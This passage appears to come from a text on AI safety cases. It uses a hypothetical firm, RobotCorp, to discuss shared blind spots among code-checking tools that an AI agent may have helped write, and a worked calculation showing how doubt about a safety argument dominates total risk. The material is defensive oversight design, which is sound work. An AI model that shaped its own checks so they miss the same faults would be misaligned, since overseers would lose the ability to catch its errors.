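Shared causes of failure matter far more when one barrier is supposed to catch what another misses, as with the redaction tool that misses the same passage twice. RobotCorp's safety case lists shared blind spots as a defeater for its code-checking tools. If the agent helped to write the tools, they may all overlook the same faults, so the company counts only tools that the agent has not worked on. It also plans to measure how often different tools miss the same defects.

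Confidence in an argument is also different from the risk that the argument calculates. Suppose RobotCorp's argument, if correct, limits the chance of harm to 1 in 10,000, and the engineers are 90.4 per cent confident that it is correct. If it is wrong, suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then up to

$$0.904 \times 0.0001 + 0.096 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00105,$$

or about 1 in 950, which is ten times RobotCorp's limit. More than 90 per cent of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Halving the calculated risk to 1 in 20,000 would lower the total by only about 4 per cent, whereas halving the doubt about the argument would lower it by about 45 per cent.
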